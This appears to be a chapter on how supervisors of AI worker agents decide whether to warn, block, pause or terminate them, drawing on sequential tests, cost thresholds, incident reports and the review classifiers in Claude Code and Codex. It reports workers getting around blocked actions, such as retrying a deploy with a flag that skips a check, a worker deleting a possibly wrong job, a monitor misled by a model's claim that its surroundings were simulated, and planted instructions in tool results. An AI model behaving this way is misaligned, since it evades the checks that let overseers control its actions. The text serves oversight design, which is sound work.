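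Suppose a supervisor is watching a worker's tool calls to see whether the worker is stuck. About 20% of a healthy worker's calls fail, compared with 80% of a stuck worker's. A failure is therefore four times as likely if the worker is stuck, and a success is four times as likely if it is healthy. The supervisor keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by four after each failure and divides it by four after each success.

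The person writing the rule then chooses two error rates: α, the acceptable chance of stopping a healthy worker, and β, the acceptable chance of clearing a stuck one. The supervisor stops the worker when the score reaches (1 − β)/α and clears it when the score falls to β/(1 − α). With α at 1% and β at 5%, these boundaries are 95 and about 1/20. *AgentAssay* (2026), which uses Wald's test to check whether a new version of an agent has got worse, gives the boundary formulas as logarithms.

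The test stops the worker once failures outnumber successes by four, which brings the score to 256, and clears it once successes outnumber failures by three, which brings the score to 1/64. If a worker's calls go fail, fail, succeed, fail, fail, succeed, fail, fail, the test stops it after the eighth call. A rule that requires three failures in a row would not have stopped it yet, because each success resets the count. On average, the test takes about six or seven calls to reach a decision on a stuck worker and about five on a healthy one.

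A false stop becomes more likely over a long session if the supervisor starts a new test each time it clears the worker. A healthy worker will go through about 40 tests in 200 calls. Because the score moves in large steps, the chance of a false stop in each test is about 0.4%, below the 1% allowed, but over 40 tests it adds up to about 14%.

Wald's boundaries also leave out the base rate. If 1 worker in 100 is stuck, a score of 256 means the worker is about 72% likely to be stuck. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) includes the base rate in the starting score and keeps collecting observations until the probability reaches a required level. Each observation is an answer from a language model, and the system chooses which model to ask next.

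In the example, multiplying by four each time assumes that the observations are independent, but an agent's failures often are not. If an outside service goes down, all of a healthy worker's calls to it will fail, and the fourth failure adds almost no evidence to the first. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by learning from past runs. It takes the scores that a second model gives a worker after each step and estimates how much more likely the whole sequence is in a failing run than in a successful one. It then finds the highest value this ratio reached in each successful run and sets the cut-off so that only a chosen share of successful runs would ever cross it. The limit on false alarms therefore applies to the whole run, however many times the supervisor checks.

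One test used questions that require several documents and permitted a false alarm rate of 40%. Stopping a run whenever the raw score fell below a fixed level caught 84% of failing runs but produced false alarms in 60% of successful ones. E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and kept the false alarm rate to 31%.

A limit of 40% is far too loose for terminating workers, and a stricter one needs more data. Under Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, a 1% limit that holds with 95% confidence requires at least 299 successful runs, and a 0.1% limit requires about 3,000. Most organisations could collect these, since ordinary runs are plentiful. Learning to recognise misbehaviour is harder because it also requires examples of it. The experiments concerned wrong answers, which are much more common than harmful actions.

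On a set of mathematics problems, stopping early with the method saved 16% of the computing but cut accuracy from 57% to 49%. That tradeoff would not be worthwhile when a correct answer is worth much more than the computing.

### Irreversible harm and slight evidence

Some people would reject this kind of calculation when the harm is irreversible. They might argue that a supervisor should stop the worker on even slight evidence, because lost work can usually be redone but nobody can take back a leaked secret. This is a version of the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the best-known statement of the principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible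 damage.

The threshold formula supports that much, because the threshold is close to zero when H is very large compared with L. In that case, a supervisor would be wrong to wait for proof.

The objection also shows that the basic formula omits "option value", the economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) discusses an argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about whether to log a redwood forest. If people will know more later, it is worth paying something to keep the forest for now, because they can still log it later but cannot restore it once it is logged. Holding a deletion command also has option value, since the supervisor can still release it later. A supervisor should therefore hold an irreversible action on somewhat weaker evidence than the formula suggests, provided that someone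 will use the time to find out more.

Stronger versions of the principle ignore probability. One is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of stopping a worker is L, and the worst outcome of letting it continue is H. Whenever H is larger, maximin requires stopping the worker even with no evidence against it, so an organisation that followed this rule could hardly run agents at all.

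The encyclopedia describes a more defensible version by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who would apply maximin only under four conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic. Holding an unfamiliar command that might erase the only copy of a customer database could meet all four. Terminating every worker that does something unusual would fail the second condition, because the organisation cares a good deal about the work it would lose.

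The principle gives little guidance when stopping can also do irreversible harm. As Sunstein writes of environmental regulation, "Everything depends on the likelihood and magnitude of the losses on all sides." Suppose a worker is moving customer records between databases, and terminating it midway would destroy $20,000 worth of them. If letting a misbehaving worker continue would destroy the same amount, the supervisor should be at least 50% sure that the worker is misbehaving before terminating it. Terminating it on a flag that is 2% likely to be right would cause an expected loss of $19,600 to avert an expected loss of $400.

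Defenders of the principle reply that the harms on the two sides are seldom so close to equal. That is probably true of most coding agents, which lose a few hours of work at worst if stopped. The exceptions are agents partway through a change that is dangerous to leave unfinished, and a supervisor should check for this before it terminates an agent.

Some philosophers would give more weight to signs of danger than to signs of safety. In a supervisor, this risks counting the same concern twice. If the model's instructions are to assume the worst when estimating p, and the threshold is already low because H is large, the supervisor will stop workers far more often than the harm at stake justifies. It is better to ask the model for its most accurate estimate and apply caution only when setting the threshold.

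### When the estimate of harm is wrong by a factor of ten

H is often a guess, and when H is much larger than L, a tenfold error in H changes the threshold almost tenfold. The table uses the worker from the earlier example and varies the harm it would do if nobody stopped it. As before, pausing averts nine-tenths of that harm.

| Harm if nobody stops the worker | Threshold for pausing | Threshold for terminating |
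|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5.3% | 60% |
| $2,000 | 0.55% | 13% |
| $20,000 | 0.06% | 1.5% |

If a flag is 17% likely to be right, as it is at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, terminating the worker is better than doing nothing when the harm is $2,000 or $20,000, but not when it is $200. An organisation that assumes the harm is $2,000 when it is actually $200 loses about $214 on average with each termination. Pausing the worker is worthwhile at all three values.

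At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, where a flag is only 2% likely to be right, terminating is worthwhile only if the harm is $20,000, while pausing is worthwhile at $2,000 and above. If the harm is actually $200, pausing is a mistake that costs only about $6 each time. An organisation with little idea of H can therefore let its supervisor pause workers fairly freely, but should not let it terminate them based on a guess.

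The formula requires the average harm, which can be far above the typical harm. If 99 incidents in 100 cost $200 and the other costs $200,000, the average is about $2,200. A rule based on the typical incident would set the threshold for terminating at 60%, when it should be about 12%. An organisation's own log may not yet contain an incident that large, so public reports of rare disasters are useful.

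## Checking that the evidence is about the worker

A supervisor can correctly compare a probability with a threshold and still stop a healthy worker if the evidence behind the probability is about something else, such as the worker's previous job, a fault in the network, or a list that somebody is halfway through moving. Engineers have documented several such cases in enough detail to show which check would have prevented the stop.

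### Gas Town's "stale" workers

Steve Yegge released Gas Town at the start of January 2026, and its workers soon began to die in the middle of their tasks. In *Gas Town Emergency User Manual* (2026), Yegge describes a search for the cause that took nearly a week. The cause was the Deacon, the AI agent that patrols the other agents. It was killing workers it had wrongly identified as stale, including entire crews. Yegge had merged 44,000 lines of contributed code that no person had read, which probably made the search harder. He avoided starting more than about 16 workers at once until he was sure that the killing had stopped.

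In Gas Town's design, the Deacon runs continuously and looks after the agents assigned to each project, but it also has supervisors of its own. An ordinary program called the daemon starts Boot, an AI agent that only decides whether the Deacon needs attention, every three minutes. Boot then exits, so each new Boot starts without earlier conversations in its context.

Boot relies mainly on the age of the Deacon's heartbeat. If the heartbeat is less than five minutes old, Boot does nothing. Between five and fifteen minutes, it sends the Deacon a reminder if messages are waiting. After fifteen minutes, it sends a message to wake the Deacon. If the Deacon's session has ended, the daemon starts a new one.

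The designers decided against leaving all of this to the daemon because an ordinary program can check that a session exists but can't read the screen and tell whether an agent is thinking deeply or has hung. They also decided against having the Deacon watch itself, since a hung agent can't notice that it has hung.

Both arguments are reasonable, but judgement alone is not enough. The Deacon is an AI agent, and it still ended healthy workers for days. The chain of watchers would not have caught it either, because a Deacon that is ending healthy workers keeps updating its own heartbeat.

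One part of the design allows a harsher action on weaker evidence. If the software that gives access to the agents' screens is unavailable, fixed code takes over from Boot. This code can't see the screens or send messages, and it restarts the Deacon once the heartbeat is stale. If the screens were available, the same heartbeat would lead to a message at most. The fallback protects against a Deacon that has really hung, but a supervisor that can see less should generally need more evidence before a restart.

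In March 2026, Gas Town was again shutting down healthy workers. This time the cause was the reaper, an automatic routine in the daemon that removes workers with nothing to do. The contributor dannomayernotabot (2026) explained the fault in pull request 3294. Each worker had a record listing its current job, and each job had a record listing its assigned worker. The developers had made the job's record authoritative and switched off the code that updated the worker's record, but the reaper still read the worker's record.

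Gas Town also reuses the names of its workers. When a worker with a reused name received a new job, the old record still pointed to a closed job, so the reaper treated the worker as idle and killed it after 15 minutes. The reaper now searches for open jobs assigned to a worker before killing it, and leaves it running if it finds one. To test the change, the contributor gave 13 jobs to workers with reused names and waited 20 minutes. The reaper killed none of them, but it had killed at least four before the change.

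The test was a single run that lasted only five minutes past the limit. It is still good evidence that the contributor had found the cause, because the kills had come at a predictable moment. It shows less about the opposite error, which is leaving a stuck worker running. The check no longer stops a worker that hangs while a job is assigned to it, so something else has to detect the hang.

A worker can also finish its job and become busy again. *We Killed Workers Mid-Thought* (2026) describes this happening in Orchestra, a tool that runs each phase of a task in a separate Claude Code session. An Orchestra worker writes a results file when it finishes, and a reaper closes the session about 30 seconds later. In two sessions, the user typed a follow-up question after the worker had finished, and the reaper killed the worker while it was answering.

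Orchestra's reaper now measures a session's processor use for three seconds before closing it. An idle session uses about 1%, and one that is producing an answer uses about 35%, so the reaper leaves the session open if its use is above roughly 17%. The developers had also considered having each worker mark itself as busy, but a worker that failed to remove the mark could never be closed. The processor check could still close a working session, because a worker waiting for a slow outside service might use no more than an idle one.

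### When silence means a broken connection

In 2012, GitHub kept its users' code on pairs of fileservers. One server in each pair was active, and the other was a standby that kept a copy of the data. If the standby stopped receiving heartbeats from the active server, it cut that server's power before taking over. This was harsh, but two servers writing to the same data could corrupt it beyond recovery.

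GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* reports that on 22 December 2012, a fault during work on the network blocked traffic between many of GitHub's servers for about 90 seconds. GitHub had put the two servers of each pair in different racks for safety, so many of them lost contact with a partner that was running normally. They sent commands to cut each other's power, but some of those commands did not get through. When the network recovered, both servers in a number of pairs were set to be the active one, and each shut the other down.

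Recovery took more than five hours. Before switching a pair back on, the engineers had to work out which server had been active, because that one held the latest data. The central logs usually showed this. When they didn't, the engineers had to start one server without its file service and read the logs stored on it.

A missing heartbeat can mean that either the worker or the connection has failed. A supervisor that watches several workers over the same connection can often tell which. Suppose it watches two, and in any given hour each worker has a 1% chance of hanging and the connection has a 0.1% chance of failing. If one worker goes silent while the other is still sending heartbeats, the connection is working and the silent worker has probably hung. If both go silent, the connection is about ten times as likely to be at fault, because the chance that both workers have hung is only 0.01%.

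GitHub's fileservers could not make this comparison, because each one watched only its partner. The calculation also assumes that workers hang independently, which is often untrue of AI agents. An outage at their model provider can stall all of them at once, though restarting them would not help then either.

The network fault began with a wrong inference about a switch that had stopped sending heartbeats. Engineers had ended a process on one of two linked switches, the devices that direct traffic between servers. The second switch stopped receiving heartbeats from the first but could detect that the physical link was still live. Its software took this combination to mean that the first switch was running in an inconsistent state, so the second switch began to operate alone, which disrupted the whole network. In fact, the process on the first switch was taking extra time to save a record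 for the engineers. The outage was caused by the second switch's rule for what to do when the heartbeats and the link gave conflicting evidence.

### A register that was half moved

Reddit's autoscaler adds servers when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. In 2016, it also replaced servers that appeared to have died. Each server added itself to a shared register in software called ZooKeeper, and the autoscaler treated any server missing from the register as unhealthy.

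On 11 August 2016, Reddit's engineers were moving to a new register. *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture* (Williams, 2017) describes their plan to turn off the autoscaler, point every server at the new register, then point the autoscaler there too and turn it back on. When they had moved about a third of the servers, Puppet, a tool that regularly resets machines to their standard configuration, restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old register, where the moved servers now counted as unhealthy, so it terminated them.

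*Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, an entry in a database of software incidents, quotes Reddit's statement that the terminations took 16 seconds. The site was down for an hour and a half, then slow for another hour and a half. It was slow because it had lost caching servers, which keep frequently used data in memory and had to refill from empty. The Register (2016) reported that ZooKeeper was the program that came back on by itself, but Williams, who led the infrastructure team, says clearly that it was the autoscaler.

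The autoscaler probably had access to evidence that the servers were healthy. It calculated how many servers Reddit needed using figures from the load balancers, which share out incoming requests. Those figures presumably showed the servers still handling requests after disappearing from the old register. But the autoscaler used the figures only to measure demand, and relied on the register alone to check health. The version Reddit built afterwards checks whether the service on each machine is working.

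### What the supervisor should read

More evidence does not always help a supervisor detect harmful conduct. Anthropic gives the classifier in auto mode the user's messages and the worker's tool calls, but removes tool results and everything the worker writes about its actions.

The transcript omits the worker's own messages because they might persuade the classifier to allow something harmful, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. It also omits tool results because that is where attackers usually plant instructions, which could mislead the classifier as well as the worker. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on the company's set of overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the worker's framing less influence.

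This is a single test on 52 actions, and Anthropic does not publish the size of the drop. The test added the messages and the tool results together, so it also can't show which of them caused the drop. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests are further evidence against relying on explanations. One monitor missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions after accepting the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

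Even without the explanations, the classifier looks beyond the literal text of a command. If a worker writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines what the script does, and it treats a chain of commands as one action.

The main drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. Suppose a worker tries to cancel "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned. The worker may have found the name by looking up the user's jobs, or it may have invented it. Anthropic's incident log includes a case between these two, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the worker searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Auto mode is designed to block such an action. It might also block a worker that had identified the job correctly, because without the search results the two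 actions would look much the same to the classifier.

A supervisor can recover some of this information by looking it up itself. It could query the cluster for the owner of job abc123, which would settle the question without relying on the worker's word. The supervisor still needs to be careful, because an attacker may be able to write in some of the places it looks. A job's owner is fairly safe to read, but its free-text description could contain planted instructions.

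The classifier also can't catch a worker whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a harmful plan, so Anthropic recommends a separate monitor that reads the reasoning. Keeping the monitor and classifier separate makes sense because a worker that hides its intentions may still reveal them through its actions, and the classifier judges those actions without having read the worker's justifications.

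A supervisor that looks for stuck workers needs almost the opposite evidence from one that checks for dangerous commands. It needs the tool results, which show whether a command failed, and the worker's latest output, which shows whether the worker is making progress. The worker also has less reason to mislead the supervisor about being stuck. An organisation that uses one model for both checks should therefore give it different evidence for each, and should not let a worker's account of its progress affect whether a dangerous command goes ahead.

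When one agent delegates a task to a subagent, the subagent's supervisor sees the first agent's instructions where the user's messages would normally be, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's actual messages are still available for comparison. It checks again when the subagent finishes, in case instructions in a web page or file have hijacked it. If the second check finds a problem, auto mode passes on the results with a warning instead of discarding them.

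### Finding the responsible worker in a team

When several workers share a task and it goes wrong, the supervisor may have good evidence against the team but little against any one member. Researchers call finding the responsible agent "failure attribution". Much of their work builds on Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs. Each run is labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step where a single correction would have made the run succeed.

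Researchers have since built two more collections. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting one error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, which has 220 failed runs with a complete record of what each agent received and produced.

*CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of systems on all three. The table gives the best result for each measure, so the two figures in a row may come from different systems.

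| Failed runs | Names the right agent | Names the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 68% | 29% |
| Who&When, automatically generated teams | 68% | 48% |
| Who&When Pro | 69% | 72% |
| TraceElephant | 71% | 38% |

The best systems identified the right agent about seven times in ten. Their success at finding the right step varied much more. It was highest on Who&When Pro, possibly because inserted errors stand out more than errors that develop naturally. Su and colleagues did not test the strongest current models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which may do better.

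An attribution that is right 70% of the time can support a pause but is weak grounds for terminating a worker. Suppose a supervisor is 80% sure that a worker on its team is misbehaving and, if one is, 70% sure which one. The worker it suspects is then only 56% likely to be the culprit. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, terminating is better than pausing only above about 59%, so the supervisor should pause that worker. If it terminated the wrong one, it would lose that worker's progress and leave the real culprit running.

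Fuller records improve attribution. Chen and colleagues' best method for reading records named the right agent in 54% of runs and the right step in 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. With the complete record, it named the right agent in 66% and the right step in 30%. They also judged that developers could not reliably assign blame in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the logs left out what the agents had been told.

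This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that its classifier did better with less material. The failures that Chen and colleagues studied were honest mistakes, and the extra material was mostly the inputs each agent had received. If a worker fails because another agent gave it false information, only a record of the worker's inputs will show that.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that predict whether a run will fail from the part that has happened so far. Given one failing run and one successful run, the best method rated the failing run as riskier 82% of the time on coding tasks and 65% of the time on tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Guessing would give 50%. A live supervisor could not expect results this good, because the method had been given the correct answer to each task and the runs had already finished. Without the correct answers, the figures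 fell to 59% on coding tasks and 26% on tau-bench.

The responsible agent is also not necessarily the one to stop. Under the definition that Chen and colleagues use, if one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the checker is responsible. That helps a developer repair the system, but a supervisor that terminated the checker would leave the agent that invents facts running with no checker.

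Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object on more basic grounds that a reader cannot tell from a transcript whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. In a collection of attacks on agents, they found that 84.9% of the successful ones had arrived in responses from outside services. But 84.6% of the tasks they had classified delivered the attack that way, so the first figure does not show that such responses are especially dangerous. Similarly, a worker that handles 85% of a team's steps will be involved in most of its failures even if it is no less reliable than the others.

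One proposed way to establish a cause is to restore the run to an earlier point, change only the suspected factor, and let the run continue. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this, and rerunning the system from the steps they suspected raised their success at finding the right step from 30% to 33%. The gain is small, and a rerun takes time that a live supervisor may not have. Rerunning is more practical once the team is paused, provided the copy runs in a sandbox where it can't repeat the harm.

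### Checks before a stop

Before ending a worker, the supervisor should take a fresh reading of its status. Suppose a finished worker receives new work at random times, every ten minutes on average. The chance that new work has arrived since the last reading is 78% if that reading is 15 minutes old, but 0.5% if it is three seconds old. Amazon Web Services had a large outage in October 2025 partly because a program acted on an outdated check.

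A worker between two steps can also look idle in a single check. quad341 (2026), another Gas Town contributor, proposed a check that looks for an idle prompt on the worker's screen, waits, and looks again before reporting the worker as idle. The proposal included tests to make sure a worker in the middle of thinking would not trigger the check.

Reading a record just before acting doesn't help if nobody has updated it. The Gas Town reaper could have read the worker's record a second before each kill and still found the old job. The rule should therefore limit the age of the record itself. If the record is older than the worker's current assignment, the supervisor should treat the worker's state as unknown and look for other evidence.

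This is one reason to require a second source that can fail separately from the first. Suppose each of two sources wrongly reports a healthy worker as dead 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only one time in 10,000. If all the errors come from a network that both sources use, both will be wrong 1% of the time, and the second source adds nothing. GitHub would have needed a signal that did not pass through the failed network, such as a direct cable between the two servers in each pair.

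Agreement between sources can be misleading when they share an origin. In another experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and restored five copies from each. At every point, the five copies behaved identically when they started from the same random seed. But when the task's tools failed at random 20% of the time, the copies behaved differently from the original run at 20 of the 24 points. The saved state omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. Comparing the copies with the original run revealed the problem immediately, which comparing them with one another could never have done because they all shared the same omission.

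The rule must also cover cases where the sources disagree. As with any second check, the supervisor can usually keep watching a worker that may be stuck, but it should hold a destructive command until it has resolved the disagreement.

The supervisor can also ask the worker a question, which uses almost no resources. If the worker seems to have hung but replies sensibly, it hasn't hung. A missing reply is weaker evidence, because the worker may not read new messages until it finishes its current step, or the question may have gone over the same broken connection as the heartbeats. The supervisor should therefore wait longer for a reply than the worker's longest normal step takes.

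If the supervisor is suspicious of the worker's conduct, it should not count the worker's answer as evidence of innocence, for the same reason that Anthropic removes the worker's explanations. The supervisor can still ask for something it can verify. For example, a worker that wants to cancel job abc123 could name the command that returned the job's ID, and the supervisor could run that command itself. If the doubt is about what the user allowed, only the user can settle it.

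Finally, the supervisor needs a way to check that it is observing workers accurately. One method is to run a dummy worker known to be healthy, using the same connection and records as the real ones. If the dummy appears to be dead, the fault is in the supervisor's monitoring, and it should not stop any worker on that evidence. A dummy that is deliberately hung would test for the opposite error, failing to recognise a stuck worker.

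The supervisor's view is least reliable while people are changing the systems it depends on. Since the 2012 outage, GitHub's policy has been to suspend automatic takeovers before any change to its network switches, however minor. Reddit's engineers had taken the same precaution with the autoscaler, but they only stopped the program, and Puppet restarted it. Williams suggests they should also have put an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, so that it would shut down immediately no matter what restarted it.

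## Choosing the mildest action that removes the danger

Even when a supervisor has confirmed that its evidence is sound, it seldom needs to end the worker's session. If the danger lies in one command, refusing that command removes the danger and lets the worker continue with the rest of the task. The supervisor should consider only the actions that would remove the danger if the worker is misbehaving, and choose the one that would do the least damage if the worker is doing nothing wrong.

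### Six actions, from a warning to termination

The table gives the usual order of severity. Isolating a worker means cutting it off from the network, shared files and other agents. This is more severe than pausing it because isolation breaks the worker's open connections to other systems, while a short pause usually leaves them intact.

| Action | What it prevents | Cost if mistaken | How to undo it | What the worker can still do |
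|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Nothing, unless the worker takes notice | A moment's distraction | Send a correction | Everything |
| Block one action | That action | Usually one retry | Approve the action | Try another way |
| Withdraw a permission | Every action that needs the permission | Part of the task has to wait | Restore the permission | Use its other permissions and anything it has already copied |
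| Pause | Any further step by the worker | Delay, also for programs waiting on it | Resume | Nothing itself, but its background jobs and subagents may carry on |
| Isolate | Further effects on other systems | Delay and broken operations | Reconnect, then repair what broke | Keep working on its own files |
| Terminate | Any further step by that session | All unsaved work | Restart from saved work, if there is any | Nothing itself, but its background jobs and subagents may carry on |

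A warning is appropriate when the evidence is weak and the worker can judge the matter for itself. When a tool returns text that looks like an attempt to hijack the worker, auto mode adds a warning before the worker reads it. A false alarm makes the worker more suspicious of a harmless page than it needs to be. The classifier keeps reviewing the worker's later actions because the worker might still obey planted instructions despite the warning.

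Blocking an action removes the danger only if the worker has no other way to get the same result. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to deploy new code failed a preliminary check, and the worker tried again with a flag that skips the check. Withdrawing the worker's permission to deploy would have closed both routes, along with any that nobody had thought of. This broader action would also have prevented a deployment that passed the check.

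The order in the table can change with the circumstances. A paused worker may be holding a lock, which reserves a shared resource and makes other programs wait, so a long pause could stop a whole service. Terminating a subagent that has spent two minutes reading a document wastes only a few cents. The supervisor should therefore rank the actions in each case by how much disruption and waste each would cause.

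### What happens after a block in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both let a worker continue after a refusal, up to a limit. Anthropic describes the current process in Claude Code's documentation, and it runs as follows:

1. The worker proposes an action. If the user's own rules or a built-in exemption don't settle the matter, the classifier reviews it.
2. If the classifier blocks the action, the worker receives a refusal where it would have received the command's output. The refusal usually names the rule that the action broke, such as the one against sending data outside the organisation.
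3. The worker looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. Its instructions are to respect the boundary and not to look for a way around it.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in the session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about each action instead. If the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes.

The user can overrule a block, but only with a fairly specific statement. For example, telling the worker that it can force-push doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing one.

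Some workers run with no user to ask. In the original design, Claude Code ended the process when such a worker reached either limit. Now it refuses the action and lets the worker continue. This preserves the work of a harmless worker that has run into a badly configured rule, but it also gives a harmful one unlimited attempts. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, a worker that makes three attempts will get at least one through 43% of the time, and a worker that makes ten will do so 84% of the time. The real figures are probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one attempt is likely to block similar ones. If an unattended worker has access to anything valuable, pausing it at the limit and leaving a message for a person would be better.

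Codex's reviewer also gives a reason with each denial. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the worker is told not to seek the same outcome through a workaround or indirect means. It may continue only with a substantially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask. Codex interrupts the worker's turn (its work in response to one user message) after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry. The reviewer checks that retry too, and although it sees the approval, it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

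Both limits are circuit breakers, rules that halt a process after a set number of failures or refusals, but they count differently. Suppose the reviewer refuses every fifth action a worker submits. Because the worker never receives three refusals in a row, Codex interrupts it only at the 50th review and Claude Code only at the 100th. Now suppose the worker is harmless and the reviewer wrongly refuses 0.4% of its actions. In a long Claude Code session, it will reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 reviewed actions. In Codex, it will almost never have ten refusals among its last 50 reviews, because old ones drop out of the count. But Codex counts within a single turn, so a worker that receives a few refusals in every turn could continue indefinitely.

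A rolling window seems better for long sessions because it measures how often the worker is refused rather than how long it has been running. An organisation could keep a second window across turns to catch a slow but persistent worker.

### Why a false block costs so little

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of denials. They don't say how many of those denials were mistaken. Codex could succeed less often after mistaken denials, because an agent that was right the first time may find it harder to think of an alternative than one that was taking a careless shortcut.

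A worker can sometimes recover easily from a mistaken block. In Claude Code, for example, the classifier blocks a command to delete a folder if the command refers to the folder by a variable whose value the classifier can't see. The worker can write out the folder's full path and submit the command again. If the worker is allowed to delete that folder, the deletion then goes ahead after a delay of a few seconds.

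A supervisor can block an action on weaker evidence than it needs to terminate a worker, because a mistaken block costs less. Suppose a retry costs ten cents and half of all false blocks also require a person's attention, which costs $5. A false block then costs $2.60 on average. If the action would do $2,000 of damage, blocking is worthwhile once the supervisor thinks there is a 0.13% chance that the action is harmful. In the earlier example, terminating a worker with $300 of unsaved work to prevent the same damage required a 13% chance, which is a hundred times higher. This comparison assumes that the blocked worker doesn't find another way to do the damage.

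About 10% of sessions at Gusto, the payroll company, include a denial by the classifier. If each denial ended the session, Gusto's engineers would presumably turn the classifier off. Anthropic reports that engineers there had already been bypassing permission checks altogether because they were tired of approving prompts.

### What repeated denials show

Two denials are usually stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on why the reviewer denied the actions. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a single block by auto mode is about 17% likely to be right. If the classifier's errors were independent, a second block would raise that probability to 98%, and a third would raise it to nearly 100%.

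The errors are rarely independent, because the same missing information can cause all of them. Suppose a worker wants to copy files to a storage account the company owns, but nobody has given the classifier that information. The classifier blocks the first attempt and will probably block the next two for the same reason. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about their systems.

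As a rough example, suppose that after one block, the classifier blocks a harmful worker's next attempt 95% of the time and a harmless worker's 80% of the time. A second block then raises the probability of misbehaviour from 17% to only about 20%, and a third raises it to 23%.

| Blocks in a row | Probability of misbehaviour if errors are independent | Probability if similar attempts share errors |
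|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 98% | 20% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 23% |

A supervisor can also mistake one judgement for several. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes an earlier version of Claude Code that reused the classifier's refusal of a network address for the rest of the turn, or for the rest of the run if no user was present. A worker that tried the address five times would receive five refusals, but the classifier would have evaluated the address only once.

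The supervisor should compare what a worker's attempts would achieve, and give more weight to attempts at the same result by different routes than to repeated attempts by one route. A worker that submits the same command three times may be stuck. But if it is refused permission to publish a file on a public site, then tries to email the file out, then tries to hide it inside a software package, it has shown that it is pursuing the forbidden result and will not accept a refusal.

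A reviewer's failure should not count as a refusal. If a review times out, Codex tells the worker that the timeout does not prove the action unsafe. Claude Code leaves a denial out of both counts if a separate safety check prevented the classifier from considering the action.

In the earlier example, the probability is about 20% after repeated blocks. The supervisor should pause the worker, since terminating it is better only above 59%. Both products do roughly this by handing the decision to a person when one is available. The person can often supply the missing fact in a sentence.

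### When to terminate at once

A supervisor has the strongest reason to skip milder actions when harm is already happening and grows by the second. For example, a program that a worker started earlier might be sending customer records to an outside server. Blocking the worker's next command would not stop the transfer, and neither would pausing the worker if the program runs separately. The supervisor has to cut the network connection and end the program. But if the worker has only proposed a command, blocking it is as fast as terminating the worker and loses nothing.

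A worker that keeps trying to reach a forbidden result is a different problem, because the reviewer might miss one of its attempts. If the supervisor can identify the permission that the worker is using, withdrawing it is enough. If the worker keeps finding new routes, the supervisor probably can't identify every permission it would need to withdraw, so it should end the session. Before doing so, it should rule out that the user asked for the result and the reviewer misunderstood.

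Termination is also appropriate when an attacker has taken over the session, because a paused worker would still have the attacker's instructions in its conversation when it resumed. A replacement worker has to start from a point before the old one read those instructions, and someone has to check any notes or files the old worker left, since they could contain the same instructions. The supervisor should keep a copy of the session for investigators, but store it where no worker will load it.

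Some engineers would terminate far more readily. They regard workers as disposable, because a new one costs almost nothing to start and gives a cleaner result than trying to reason with a worker that has gone wrong. They are right if four conditions hold:

- The worker saves its progress somewhere other than its own conversation.
- Repeating a step does no harm, as with running a test again but not with sending a payment.
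- The worker is not in the middle of a change that other systems depend on.
- The cause of the trouble will not affect the replacement too.

Suppose a worker costs $50 an hour in computing and staff time and saves its progress every ten minutes. Terminating it wastes about $4 of work on average. If pausing it would cost $10 in delay, terminating it is the milder action. But if the worker had saved nothing for six hours, terminating it would waste $300 of work, and pausing it would be milder.

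The last condition is easy to overlook. STRATUS, a system in which AI agents repair faults in cloud services, solved eight problems on one benchmark by restarting the failing programs. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *STRATUS* that this worked because the benchmark's artificial faults did not survive a restart. A wrong setting or a broken disk would survive one. Restarting a worker with a contradictory task would not help either, since its replacement will receive the same task.

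### Stopping a worker safely

Stopping a worker can do more harm than the worker would have done. Chen and colleagues give the example of upgrading a service by shutting down its copies, installing a patch and starting three copies again. They measure a fault's severity as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. During the upgrade, severity starts at 15, rises to 22 and ends at 11. A supervisor that stopped the worker when severity was 22 would leave the service in a worse state than if the worker had never started.

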